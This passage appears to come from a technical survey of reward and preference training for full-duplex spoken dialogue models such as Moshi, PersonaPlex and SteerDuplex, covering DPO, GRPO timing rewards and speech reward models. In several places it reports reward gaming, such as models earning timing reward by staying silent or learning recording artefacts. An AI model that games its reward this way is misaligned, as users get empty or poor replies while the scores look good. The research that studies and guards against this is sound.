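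3. A language model, Mistral Large 2, read the transcript and scored each of Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to respond. A low score on any of these marked the reply as bad. Language models often misjudge timestamps, so a program also checked the timing.
4. If the content was bad, Mistral wrote a better reply. If Moshi had interrupted, the team moved the reply to after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer to follow the user's words.
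5. A speech synthesiser recreated the user's side in an artificial voice, with every word at its original time. It also spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice.

The context of each pair runs from the start of the conversation to the user's last words before the bad reply. Using each context only once, the team obtained 154,301 pairs. Only the timing was wrong in 57% of them, only the content in 20%, and both in 23%. In 82% of the timing-only pairs, Moshi failed to answer, and in the rest it interrupted.

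### Training on the text stream alone

Wu and colleagues trained Moshi with a form of DPO that divides by the length of each reply:

loss = −log σ( β × [ gain on chosen / its length − gain on rejected / its length ] )

The gain is again the rise in log probability since the start of training, but it counts only Moshi's text tokens. The model still receives both speakers' audio as input. A text-only loss can also teach timing, because the padding tokens mark when Moshi says each word. If Moshi interrupts, and the corrected reply uses the same words but starts one second later, the corrected text stream has about 12 more padding tokens before the first word.

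The team tried several ways of including the audio tokens in the loss. Question answering is the average over three sets of spoken questions. Safety is the average over two tests, one of which also checks that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests:

| Training | Question answering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% |
| DPO on text | 39.2% | 77.8% |
| DPO on text and audio, one combined loss | 35.5% | 69.7% |
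| DPO on text and audio, two separate losses | 35.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO on text, imitation of the chosen audio | 34.3% | 78.3% |

DPO on both text and audio tokens left Moshi slightly worse than it was without preference training. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the chosen replies have better content and timing but don't necessarily sound better. The number of audio tokens may add to the problem. A ten-second reply has 1,000 audio tokens and 125 text tokens, only about 44 of which are words, so most of the terms in a combined loss concern sounds that had nothing to do with the judge's decision.

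Training with the text-only loss sometimes clearly changed Moshi's behaviour. For example, when a user asked how best to break into someone's house, the original model offered tips, but the trained version declined.

### Why the model began to talk faster

The results depended heavily on which failures the pairs contained. Replay length is the number of words Moshi produces before reaching 20 padding tokens, and it rises when Moshi speaks faster or for longer.

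| Training pairs | Number | Question answering | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Bad content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Silence only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| All pairs with unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

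Pairs in which Moshi had failed to answer produced almost the whole improvement on their own. Pairs that corrected only the content of its answers lowered safety and barely improved question answering. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from Moshi answering more readily, and less from better knowledge. But the pairs in which Moshi had failed to answer also contain answers written by Mistral, so Moshi may have learned something from their content too.

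The silence pairs also made Moshi speak much faster. In these pairs, the rejected text stream is mostly padding and the chosen one contains words, so the loss makes padding less likely. But padding also spaces out the words within a sentence, so making it less likely probably shortens those gaps too.

For the final mix, the team cut the silence-only pairs to about 9,000 and kept about 16,000 interruption-only pairs. Pairs with bad content, with or without a timing fault, made up 73% of the mix. Replay length was still two and a half times its original value. DPO without the division by length raised replay length only to 24.1, but question answering then hardly improved (36.2%). For live use, the team applied a padding multiplier of 2, evidently to slow Moshi down.

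The same pairs had a stronger side effect on a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. Its safety score rose from 66.2% to 77.2% and its question answering from 37.2% to 38.2%, but its replay length rose from 19.3 to 91.3. Its pronunciation also became less clear. A speech recogniser's transcript differed from the intended text in 5.9% of words, up from 3.8%. This error rate fell slightly with the original voice. Wu and colleagues think the mismatch between the new voice and the voice in the training recordings caused the problem.

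#### Ratings of longer conversations

To test the trained model in conversation, the team had people talk to both versions for between 30 seconds and just over two minutes. Other people then rated the transcripts for coherence, engagement, and relevance and helpfulness. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on all three. At about 90 and 120 seconds, it was still rated more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed.

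Wu and colleagues note that most of their pairs correct the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had less training on later turns. The analysis covered 99 conversations with each version. Because the raters worked from transcripts, their scores provide little evidence of whether listeners minded the faster speech.

### What a transcript leaves out

Users react often in these conversations, but their reactions are not used as the reward. The judge is prompted to evaluate each of Moshi's replies in light of the turns before it, so it is not asked to consider a complaint such as "no, no, the sauce", which comes after the bad reply. The chosen replies reflect Mistral's judgments of what is better, guided by the developers' instructions that replies be short, informal, cheerful and a bit funny.

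The process loses tone of voice at two stages. The judge sees only text, even when it scores whether Moshi sounded lively or tired. The synthetic recordings then preserve the user's pauses and rhythm but not their identity or subtle changes in tone. Moshi therefore has little chance to learn to respond differently to an irritated voice, even though its audio tokens could represent one.

Later projects recover part of what is missing. *ConversationalVoice* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding real conversations as separate streams for the two speakers. The method guides the synthesis with samples of each speaker's voice and acoustic cues from each utterance, so it requires the original audio. In *CharDuplex* (2026), the policy hears the user's speech during reinforcement learning, but the AI judge still scores the text of the dialogue. *HiPLEX* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning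 to turn-taking, also uses transcripts to evaluate answer quality.

### Rewarding sound as well as words

A preference pair can teach a model about sound if both replies use the same words. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built such pairs from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations between people. Their dialogue model wrote ten possible replies for each turn and spoke each one in ten ways. The team then made four sets of pairs:

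- **Meaning (51,100 pairs).** A language model scored the text of each reply for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation. The team also rejected repetitive replies.
- **Audio quality (32,000 pairs).** UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech, picked the best and worst spoken versions of the same text.
- **Intelligibility (61,000 pairs).** The chosen version was the one that a speech recogniser transcribed most accurately.
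- **Emotion (21,600 pairs).** The chosen version was the one closest in emotion to what the person in the original call had said.

Like Wu and colleagues, Arora and colleagues found that a loss on text tokens alone worked best for the meaning pairs. For the other three sets, they applied DPO to the speech, conditioned on text that was the same for both responses. The preference then concerns only the sound, so the audio tokens are the right ones to train.

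The next table shows how a turn-based model changed. The second row combines four models, each trained on one set of pairs and tested on the matching measure:

| Training | Meaning (0 to 10) | Audio quality (UTMOS) | Word errors | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One set at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | not tested |
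| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each set improved the quality it targeted, and combining the first three preserved most of the gains. But when the team trained on all four sets, the emotion rank became worse than before any preference training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the meaning judge favours safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. Emotion pairs also made up only 13% of the data, and the method mixes the sets without controlling how much each goal counts. The rank is an average position among five systems, so it doesn't show how large the difference in emotion was.

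The sound results also have a weakness, because UTMOS both chose the audio quality pairs and measured the improvement. The emotion pairs and the emotion rank likewise relied on the same program. People did not rate the results, so the scores don't show that listeners would notice an improvement.

The team also applied the method to a full-duplex model that speaks in short blocks. It summed the log probabilities of all the blocks in a reply and used the total in the DPO loss, which avoided judging half-finished sentences. The judge's score for meaning rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, but other measures of the text improved more clearly.

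### Why reinforcement learning transfers badly to speech

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, published in the Findings of the ACL conference, tested whether AI judges can supply a useful reward for sound. Two open speech models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, each answered 40 prompts about eight times. People rated the wording from a transcript and the sound from the audio, and five AI judges scored the same answers for both. The researchers then compared how the people and the judges ranked the answers to each prompt, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation:

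| Model that gave the answers | Agreement on meaning | Agreement on sound |
|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio | 0.38 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.46 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.51 |

All five judges were worse at ranking answers by sound than by meaning, and some were close to useless at ranking VITA-Audio's answers by sound. One reason may be that answers to the same prompt sounded very similar. For VITA-Audio, the variance of people's ratings within a prompt was 1.07 for meaning but only 0.39 for sound.

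GRPO can amplify this noise because it rescales the rewards within each group. If a judge scores four similar-sounding answers 3, 3, 3 and 4, the last one gets the same advantage as it would for being the only correct answer of four to a factual question, even if the extra point was an accident.

Text and speech tokens also affect the model's parameters differently. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training would make, separately for each kind of token. On average, the two gradients had almost unrelated directions, and the text gradient was much larger. Improving the words therefore does little for the voice. Every speech token in a reply also receives the same credit, and the many small, noisy changes can add up to an unnatural rhythm or tone.

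#### Preferences for the words, imitation for the voice

The WavAlign method uses preferences only for the text tokens and trains the voice by imitating examples:

loss = (1 − λ) × imitation loss on all tokens + λ × GRPO loss on text tokens

The weight λ changes during training. The model generates four spoken replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listens to them and scores each from 1 to 5:

λ = 0.8 × σ( k × (best score − 3) ) × variance of the scores / 4

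Here k sets how sharply λ responds to the best score. GRPO gets more weight when at least one reply is good and the scores are well spread out. If k is 1 and the scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 1.25 and λ is 0.22, so imitation has 78% of the weight. If all four scores are equal, λ is zero. The team also smooths λ over successive steps, and results were worse without it.

These are the results for VITA-Audio. The first test covers knowledge and reasoning, and the second covers speaking style, including role play and empathy:

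| Training | Knowledge and reasoning (OpenAudioBench) | Speaking style (VStyle) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| Imitation only | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| WavAlign | 57.6 | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens made both the answers and the voice much worse. The pairs were based on an average of the meaning and sound scores, so the chosen reply could have better words but a worse voice. Arora and colleagues avoided this conflict by keeping the words the same in both replies. GRPO on all tokens did far less damage. It still lowered VITA-Audio's style score, but it raised Kimi-Audio's from 2.56 to 2.65, compared with 2.90 for WavAlign.

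Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the reward model and the judge for VStyle, so the style scores call for some caution. Gemini's rankings of how VITA-Audio's answers sounded had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's rankings. A blind comparison on 80 prompts, with three raters for each, provides stronger evidence. The raters found the trained VITA-Audio more natural on 66% of prompts and the original more natural on 20%. The comparison didn't include a model trained only by imitation, so it doesn't show how much the preferences contributed.

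### Scoring whole conversations

A spoken dialogue model may sound right in a single reply but not over a longer conversation. In *WavBench* (2026), which tests such models, the best audio score was 3.50 for single exchanges, but all models scored between 1.05 and 1.25 in longer dialogues. Their text scores rose in the longer dialogues, so a judge that read only transcripts would have missed the decline.

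Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, therefore trained a reward model on spoken conversations of up to 16 turns. It is a scoring model built from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio, and it learned from two kinds of pair:

- About 10,900 pairs contrast a recording of real people with a synthetic version of the same words. The recordings come from YouTube, acted dialogues and a studio. The real recording is always the chosen one.
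- Another 2,500 pairs contrast a dialogue in written style with a version in spoken style, which has fillers and broken-off sentences. The same speech synthesiser reads both, and the spoken style is the chosen one.

The usual method, computing a score from the last position in the sequence, gave 52% accuracy on the pairs of real and synthetic speech, about the same as guessing. Averaging over all positions raised this to 97%, perhaps because information about the voices is spread throughout the conversation. A penalty that keeps scores near zero raised overall accuracy from 95.4% to 96.7%, although it had lowered accuracy for BaseReward.

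The two kinds of pair differed greatly in difficulty for general-purpose models:

| Judge | Real or synthetic speech | Spoken or written style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 96.6% | 97.2% |

Spoken style is largely a matter of wording, which existing models already judge well. SDiaReward is better at recognising real speech, which may not be the same as recognising speech that people prefer. The team assigned the labels by rule, then asked people to check 75 pairs. On 20 pairs drawn at random, the raters agreed with the label only 77% of the time. A reward model that matches nearly all the labels may therefore have learned what separates real recordings from synthetic ones, including differences that listeners don't care about.

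Lu and colleagues tested for this shortcut with three speech synthesisers absent from the training data. SDiaReward still scored the real speech higher in 91% to 98% of pairs, whereas a fake-audio detector fell to 39% on one of them. SDiaReward also gave higher scores to a synthesiser designed for dialogue than to the other two. This suggests that it measures more than the artefacts the detector detects. But it was right on every YouTube pair, where background noise could also reveal which recording was real.

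The distinction matters because a speech model's output is all synthetic. During reinforcement learning, the reward model would have to rank several artificial voices, while these tests always include a real one. Lu and colleagues have not yet used SDiaReward to train a dialogue model. Its scores also depend on the type of recording. Correct choices from studio recordings score lower than those from YouTube, so a policy might learn to imitate the sound of a YouTube recording instead of speaking more naturally.

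## Rewarding when a speech model talks and when it listens

Preference pairs changed Moshi's timing only indirectly, and they also made the model talk faster. Developers can reward timing directly, because a program can measure from a recording when each speaker starts and stops talking. But the right moment to speak also depends on what the user means to do next.

### Four behaviours and one measure

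Most timing rewards cover some or all of four behaviours. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, define them as follows:

- **Pause handling:** staying silent while the user hesitates.
- **Turn-taking:** answering promptly once the user has finished.
- **Backchanneling:** giving short signals such as "mm-hm" while the user keeps talking.
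- **Interruption handling:** stopping when the user breaks in, then responding.

The usual test, Full-Duplex-Bench, plays recordings to a model and measures its takeover rate, the share of recordings in which it takes the turn and speaks at length. A lower rate is better on recordings that test pauses and backchannels, and a higher one on those that test finished turns and interruptions.

Suppose a cook asks a question in two recordings that start with the same words:

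| Time | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 1.6 s | "How long do I boil the potatoes" | "How long do I boil the potatoes" |
| 1.6 to 2.4 s | silence | silence |
| From 2.4 s | "if they're cut small?" | silence |
| Right action at 2.0 s | wait | answer |

At two seconds, only intonation could show that the cook has more to say. A model that answers after any silence of 0.4 seconds would take over in both recordings. That is the best possible result for turn-taking but the worst for pauses. Many models come close to behaving this way. In *FLEXI* (2025), another benchmark, every model except Moshi took over in about 90% of pauses.

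### How a timing reward can damage the words

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, even if the reward measures only timing. Suppose one sampled reply starts after 0.4 seconds and rambles, while another starts after 1.5 seconds and answers the question. If the reward favors the earlier start, training makes the rambling words more likely and the useful ones less likely.

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *ASPIRin* when they trained Moshi with GRPO. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, the trained model rambled about a friend's dog and kept repeating "you know".

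Their own method treats each step as a choice between two states: speech, which covers all word tokens, and silence, which covers padding. GRPO then changes the probability of the state instead of the probability of a particular word. The reward is the product of two shares:

reward = share of utterances that overlap the user by at most 1 second × share that start within 1 second of the user finishing

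If the model makes four utterances, of which three meet the first condition and two meet the second, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Missing a turn completely does not lower the reward, because both shares count only the utterances the model makes.

The table compares the original Moshi with versions trained on 43 hours of conversation. GPT-4o scored the replies:

| Measure | Moshi | GRPO on tokens | ASPIRin |
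|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in natural pauses | 49.5% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| Takeovers in synthetic pauses | 46.7% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
| Takeovers in the backchannel test | 43.6% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Finished turns taken | 74.8% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| Delay after a finished turn | 0.16 s | 0.15 s | 0.27 s |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.16 s | 0.61 s | 0.99 s |
| Quality of reply after an interruption (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

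ASPIRin avoided most of the damage that ordinary GRPO caused, but it improved only modestly on the original Moshi. It took over less often in the backchannel test and responded sooner to interruptions, but it took about a tenth of a second longer to reply to finished turns and did slightly worse on synthetic pauses.

Delaying the user's recording by three seconds was a much simpler change and had a larger effect. It cut the original Moshi's takeovers during natural pauses from 98.0% to 49.5%, probably because it gave Moshi time to finish its opening phrase. All the figures in the table include this delay.

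### Rewarding all four behaviours together

Ohashi and colleagues gave each behaviour its own reward. They cut short segments from recordings of human conversations, each showing one of the four behaviours, and had the model take one speaker's place. The rewards work as follows:

- In a pause, the model loses reward if it speaks for longer than a brief moment.
- After a finished turn, the reward falls as the delay grows.
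- For backchannels, the reward is higher when the model's short sounds come close to those of the real listener, without extra sounds or takeovers.
- After an interruption, the reward falls with the delay between the end of the user's words and the model's reply.

To keep the content of the replies from getting worse, the team also uses a language model to score transcripts of replies to finished turns and interruptions. They normalise this score separately from the timing reward, so neither dominates because of its scale.

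After training on Seamless Interaction, one collection of conversations, Moshi took over in 46.3% of natural pauses, down from 52.8%, and took its turn after 95.8% of finished turns, up from 73.9%. Its delay after interruptions fell from 1.38 to 0.41 seconds. Its reply quality rose slightly, from 3.44 to 3.63, which suggests that a content reward can prevent the damage without a separate policy for choosing between speech and silence.

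However, Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* (2026), the description published with the trained model, notes that designing rewards by hand becomes harder as the number of behaviours grows. It adds that the conversational style of the training data can affect how safely the model behaves.

### Separate decisions about when and what

*HiPLEX* also rewards all four behaviours but divides each step into two decisions. The control policy chooses between padding, the end of padding, and content. If it chooses content, the content policy picks the word:

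P(word) = P(content) × P(word, given content)

Suppose the model gives content tokens a total probability of 30%, including 12% for "add". If the model produces content, the probability that the token is "add" is 40%. Timing rewards train the 30%, and a language model's score for the reply trains the 40%. Both numbers come from the model's existing output, so the method needs no new parameters. ASPIRin's published formula instead adds up the raw scores of all the tokens in a state, which generally doesn't give the model's probability of speaking.

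HiPLEX also changes which steps receive credit. If the user finishes at 2.0 seconds and the model answers at 3.2 seconds, the penalty for lateness falls on the 15 steps of waiting in between, not on the step where the model speaks, because penalizing that step could teach the model not to answer at all. When credit went to the same number of randomly chosen steps instead, the model almost stopped talking and took its turn only 6.7% of the time after the user finished.

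The team compared HiPLEX with its own version of Ohashi and colleagues' method, labelled GRPO below. PersonaPlex is a model based on Moshi that lets developers set its role and voice:

| Model | Takeovers in natural pauses | Takeovers in the backchannel test | Finished turns taken | Delay after an interruption | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 57.9% | 47.3% | 38.7% | 0.85 s | 3.77 |
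| Moshi, GRPO | 45.4% | 30.9% | 99.2% | 0.66 s | 3.94 |
| Moshi, HiPLEX | 30.6% | 12.7% | 100.0% | 0.44 s | 4.08 |
| PersonaPlex | 42.6% | 21.8% | 88.2% | 0.71 s | 2.69 |
| PersonaPlex, GRPO | 44.4% | 23.6% | 88.2% | 0.55 s | 2.71 |
| PersonaPlex, HiPLEX | 21.8% | 1.8% | 71.4% | 0.59 s | 2.94 |

PersonaPlex showed better restraint, but it took its turn less often after the user had finished speaking than it did before training, and it responded to interruptions slightly more slowly than with GRPO. On Moshi, both methods raised the takeover rate during synthetic pauses from 41.6% to 100%.

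That last figure depends heavily on the test procedure. Ohashi and colleagues report 30.7% for their trained Moshi on the same synthetic pauses, but the HiPLEX team measured 100% for the released version of that model. The results probably differ because only Ohashi and colleagues added silence before each recording. Takeover rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

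Splitting the policy into control and content parts was not enough to preserve the quality of replies. Without the content reward, HiPLEX's reply quality fell from 4.08 to 2.33, while ordinary GRPO without that reward still scored 3.86. The control and content policies share all their parameters, so an update meant to change when the model speaks can also change what it says.

### Telling an interruption from a backchannel

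A speech model should keep talking when the user says "uh-huh" and stop when the user says "wait", but both begin as a second voice over the model's own. Training that only makes the model stop more readily will make it handle more interruptions correctly, but it will also make it stop for more backchannels like "uh-huh".

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, tested the reinforcement-learned version of Moshi that Kyutai released. It stopped talking for 59.4% of interruptions, up from 47.2% before that training, but also for 40.7% of backchannels such as "uh-huh", up from 27.1%. On a standard measure of how well a listener tells two signals apart, it distinguished interruptions from backchannels no better than the original. It also talked more when nobody was speaking to it. When one question was followed by 100 seconds of silence, it spoke for 52 seconds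 on average, up from 13.

Training with GRPO similarly made Lychee-FD, another open model, talk into silence. The problem disappeared when the team gave credit only to decisions the model made while speaking. Ordinary GRPO had also been applying the reward for one interruption to later decisions about whether to start a new turn.

Hu and colleagues propose calculating the reward instead of estimating it from samples. A model with an explicit stop decision gives a probability of stopping at each step, p₁, p₂ and so on. The probability that it stops at some point in a two-second window is:

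S = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

If the model has a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of stopping at three successive steps, its overall chance of stopping, S, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The loss is −log S for an interruption and −log(1 − S) for a backchannel. The model can learn from this loss even when it is almost always wrong. With GRPO, by contrast, if S is 2% for an interruption, all 16 sampled replies in a group will fail to stop 72% of the time, and the group then provides no learning signal.

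The method reduced both kinds of error on all four models the team trained. Lychee-FD stopped for 85.3% of interruptions and 50.5% of backchannels before training, and for 95.9% and 12.8% after. With ordinary GRPO, the figures were 61.3% and 0.3%, so the model rarely stopped by mistake but ignored many real interruptions. The comparison with GRPO somewhat favours the new method, which used 8 to 16 times as many different training situations, and the team did not tune GRPO's settings.

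### Silence as a way to earn the reward

A speech model can avoid interrupting anyone by staying silent. *STEERDUPLEX* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a reward for promptness alone left 25 of 96 outputs empty, and a combined reward still left four empty.

SteerDuplex is a version of Moshi from Scale AI and the University of Maryland that follows instructions about tone, persona and speaking style. After supervised fine-tuning, the team applied two stages of reinforcement learning. To keep the model from earning reward by staying silent, they gave credit for handling an interruption only if the model had been speaking before it. They also rewarded longer answers and, in the second stage, continuing to speak through noise and backchannels.

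| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response after an interruption | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Continues after a user's backchannel | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Recovers after the user talks to someone else | 42% | 48% |
| Recovers after background speech | 60% | 59% |
| Barges in during synthetic pauses (lower is better) | 26.5% | 9% |

The model improved at handling interruptions and pauses, but not at recovering from background speech. It also took its turn 40 milliseconds later on average. In longer test conversations, it more often cut its own utterances short while the other side was speaking, in 32.3% of cases, up from 23.6%.

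These goals conflicted more as training went on. After the version in the table, the reward for handling interruptions kept rising, from 0.45 to 0.79, but the time the model kept talking after a user's backchannel fell from 3.2 to 2.0 seconds, below its level before reinforcement learning.

A second training run also reached 9% on synthetic pauses, which makes that result more convincing. But scores on the repeated tests, including the pause test, are averages of the three highest-scoring runs, and Tyagi and colleagues say this may inflate them.

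The SteerDuplex team also found problems with Full-Duplex-Bench. Of its 216 natural pause recordings, 100 overlapped with conversations in SteerDuplex's training data, so the team relied on the synthetic pause recordings for that test. The official pause recordings also end within about a tenth of a second of the user's last word, which is too soon to show whether a model that waited would then have answered.

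### A reward model for timing and content

Hand-written rules measure delays and overlaps but don't check whether they made sense in the conversation. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (ACL 2026), Chen, Ji and colleagues trained a model to judge both content and timing. It takes each speaker's audio on a separate track and writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing. It then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

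The timing analysis distinguishes pauses, which are silences within one person's turn, from gaps, which are silences between two people's turns. The silence in the cook's first recording is a pause, so answering during it is an error. The content analysis covers failures such as forgetting the earlier conversation after an interruption.

The team first taught Qwen2.5-Omni to locate speech, silence and overlap. They then trained it to imitate analyses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from timestamped transcripts. Finally, they used GRPO to reward it for matching the correct score and using the right format. Most of the training data came from 6,361 synthetic dialogues in which the team controlled the timing and knew where the errors were.

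| Judge | Synthetic dialogues like the training data | Real conversations between people and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni before training | 7.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 61.4% |
| Trained reward model | 98.5% | 77.3% |

The trained model's large lead shrinks on real conversations, which are the ones that matter for training. The percentages in that column are all consistent with a test of 44 conversations. If the test was that size, the model leads GPT-4o by only four conversations.

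The single score also limits what a policy can learn. A well-timed reply with a factual mistake gets the same 0 as one that is both late and wrong. If all of a policy's replies have some fault, GRPO gets no signal about which was closest to acceptable. The two written analyses could help a developer find the fault, but the reward doesn't include them.

### An interaction model that works in 200-millisecond steps

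Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a research preview published in May 2026, describes a much larger system that takes in audio, video and text continuously. It alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output, so it can speak while it listens and watches. The model has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. A second model works in the background on tasks that need longer reasoning or tools.

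The company compared it with commercial voice models at their fastest settings, except where a model has only one:

| Model | Delay before taking a turn | Average on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 0.40 s | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.57 s | 54.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0 | 1.18 s | 46.8 |

Version 1.5 of the benchmark covers interruptions, backchannels, background speech and users talking to someone else. The model did less well on questions about live video, answering 54.0% correctly, compared with 57.5% for GPT-Realtime-2.0.

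Thinking Machines also built tests of whether a model speaks at the right moment. In one, a user might ask for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. In another, the model has to supply the right word each time the user slips into another language, without waiting for the user to stop. A response counts only if both its meaning and timing are right. For video, the company tested whether the model could count exercise repetitions aloud or say when an action started and stopped. It reports that existing commercial models stayed silent or gave wrong answers on these visual tasks.

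The company doesn't disclose how it trained the model to time its speech. Its account of post-training covers only refusals, including synthetic spoken refusals and multi-turn examples from automated attempts to provoke unsafe answers, and describes no timing rewards or preference data. The results could therefore come from the architecture, the pretraining data, post-training or the model's size. The company ran these comparisons itself. *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (Thinking Machines, 2026) invites outside researchers to develop independent tests of real-time interaction.

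### Speaking up without being asked

A good listener sometimes speaks before the other person has finished, for example to warn a cook that the oil is about to catch fire. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They wrote 40 monologues and changed one sentence in each so that the speaker asked a question, made a false claim, described an imminent danger or said something neutral. They also shortened the pauses between words so that silence would not prompt the model to speak.

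The table shows how often each model started speaking within four seconds of that sentence. In the last column, a neutral sentence was followed by 1.5 seconds of silence:

| Model | Direct question | False claim | Danger | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Moshi after reinforcement learning | 15% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| PersonaPlex | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| PersonaPlex after reinforcement learning | 21% | 2% | 4% | 56% |

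After a neutral sentence without added silence, the original Moshi spoke 7% of the time and the original PersonaPlex 10%, so false claims and dangers made little difference to how often they spoke. Explicitly asking the models to interrupt if the speaker said something wrong or unsafe didn't help. The two versions trained with reinforcement learning, both released by Kyutai, spoke up about false claims and dangers even less often than the originals.

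Both models also rarely objected or warned when they had time to reply. Given ten seconds of silence after the sentence, PersonaPlex almost always spoke, but it challenged only 15% of false claims and warned about only 7% of dangers. Moshi spoke less than half the time, and when it did, it challenged only 14% of false claims and warned about only 4% of dangers. A language model judged the replies, but the rates are low enough that moderate judging errors would not change the conclusion for these two models. The monologues used synthetic voices, and the study did not test Thinking Machines' model. *FLEXI* found that commercial models' replies showed they could recognise emergencies, but the models tended to keep listening instead of interrupting.

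The usual rewards don't encourage a model to speak up and may discourage it from doing so. ASPIRin's reward would count a warning as a failure if it overlapped the user's speech by more than a second. The pause rewards penalise a model for speaking at length when the user hesitates, even if the user has forgotten a word and would welcome help.

Takeover rates miss this problem because they measure whether a model spoke, not whether it helped. *DUPLEXACT* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each action twice, first on whether the model acted at the right moment and then on whether what it did next fitted the situation. Its benchmark has 4,691 examples covering eight actions, including interrupting the user for safety reasons. Across the 14 models tested, following through was a weakness even when the immediate action was right.

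## Rewards from recordings of an interaction: marked moments, faces and gaze

Most people can say whether a half-hour conversation with an assistant went well, but a training algorithm can learn little from that one answer because it doesn't show which turns made the conversation good or bad. In a collection of video calls that several of the studies below use, a conversation averages 31 minutes and 159 turns. If training gives every turn the same credit, it reinforces the dull remarks in a good conversation along with the helpful ones. Recordings offer more evidence for this credit assignment problem. Raters can go back and mark the moments that mattered, or software can estimate how the listener was reacting at each one.

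### Marking progress and mistakes

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes an early large-scale attempt to learn rewards from marked moments. The experiments used a simulated house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions and another, the solver, responds. An agent first learned to play the solver by imitating people. It received images and the setter's words, and could move around, handle objects and answer questions.

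People then played five-minute episodes with this agent. Raters watched the recordings from the agent's point of view and clicked whenever the agent made clear progress towards the current goal or a clear mistake. If the person asked the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, for example, picking up the roll counted as progress and dropping it on the floor counted as a mistake. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Some episodes involved two people, and in others a second person took over from the agent when it was failing, so the recording showed both the mistake and its correction.

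The team chose marks because whole episodes are hard to compare. Two free-form episodes differ in their rooms, tasks and conversations, and even episodes that start identically soon diverge. The team's **inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model** therefore compares two moments from the same episode. A reward model takes in everything up to a given moment and outputs a utility U, a number for how well things stand at that point. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the later one counts as preferred. If the rater marked a mistake, the earlier one does. In its usual form, the loss is:

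loss = −log σ( U(preferred moment) − U(other moment) )

The paper prints this formula with different signs. Minimising the printed version would push the utilities in the same direction as minimising this one, but the push would not fade as the gap grew.

Suppose the setter asks for a cup. The utility is 0.2 at the start, 0.9 when the agent picks up the cup and 0.4 after the agent drops it. A progress mark between the first two moments gives a loss of 0.40, and a mistake mark between the last two gives a loss of 0.47. The team ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, so the start and the moment after the drop are not compared directly.

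During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the change in utility:

reward = U(after the step) − U(before the step)

The agent gets +0.7 for picking up the cup and −0.5 for dropping it. The total, +0.2, is the final utility minus the initial utility. This makes the reward harder to exploit, because repeatedly picking up and dropping the cup earns nothing if the utility returns to the same value each time.

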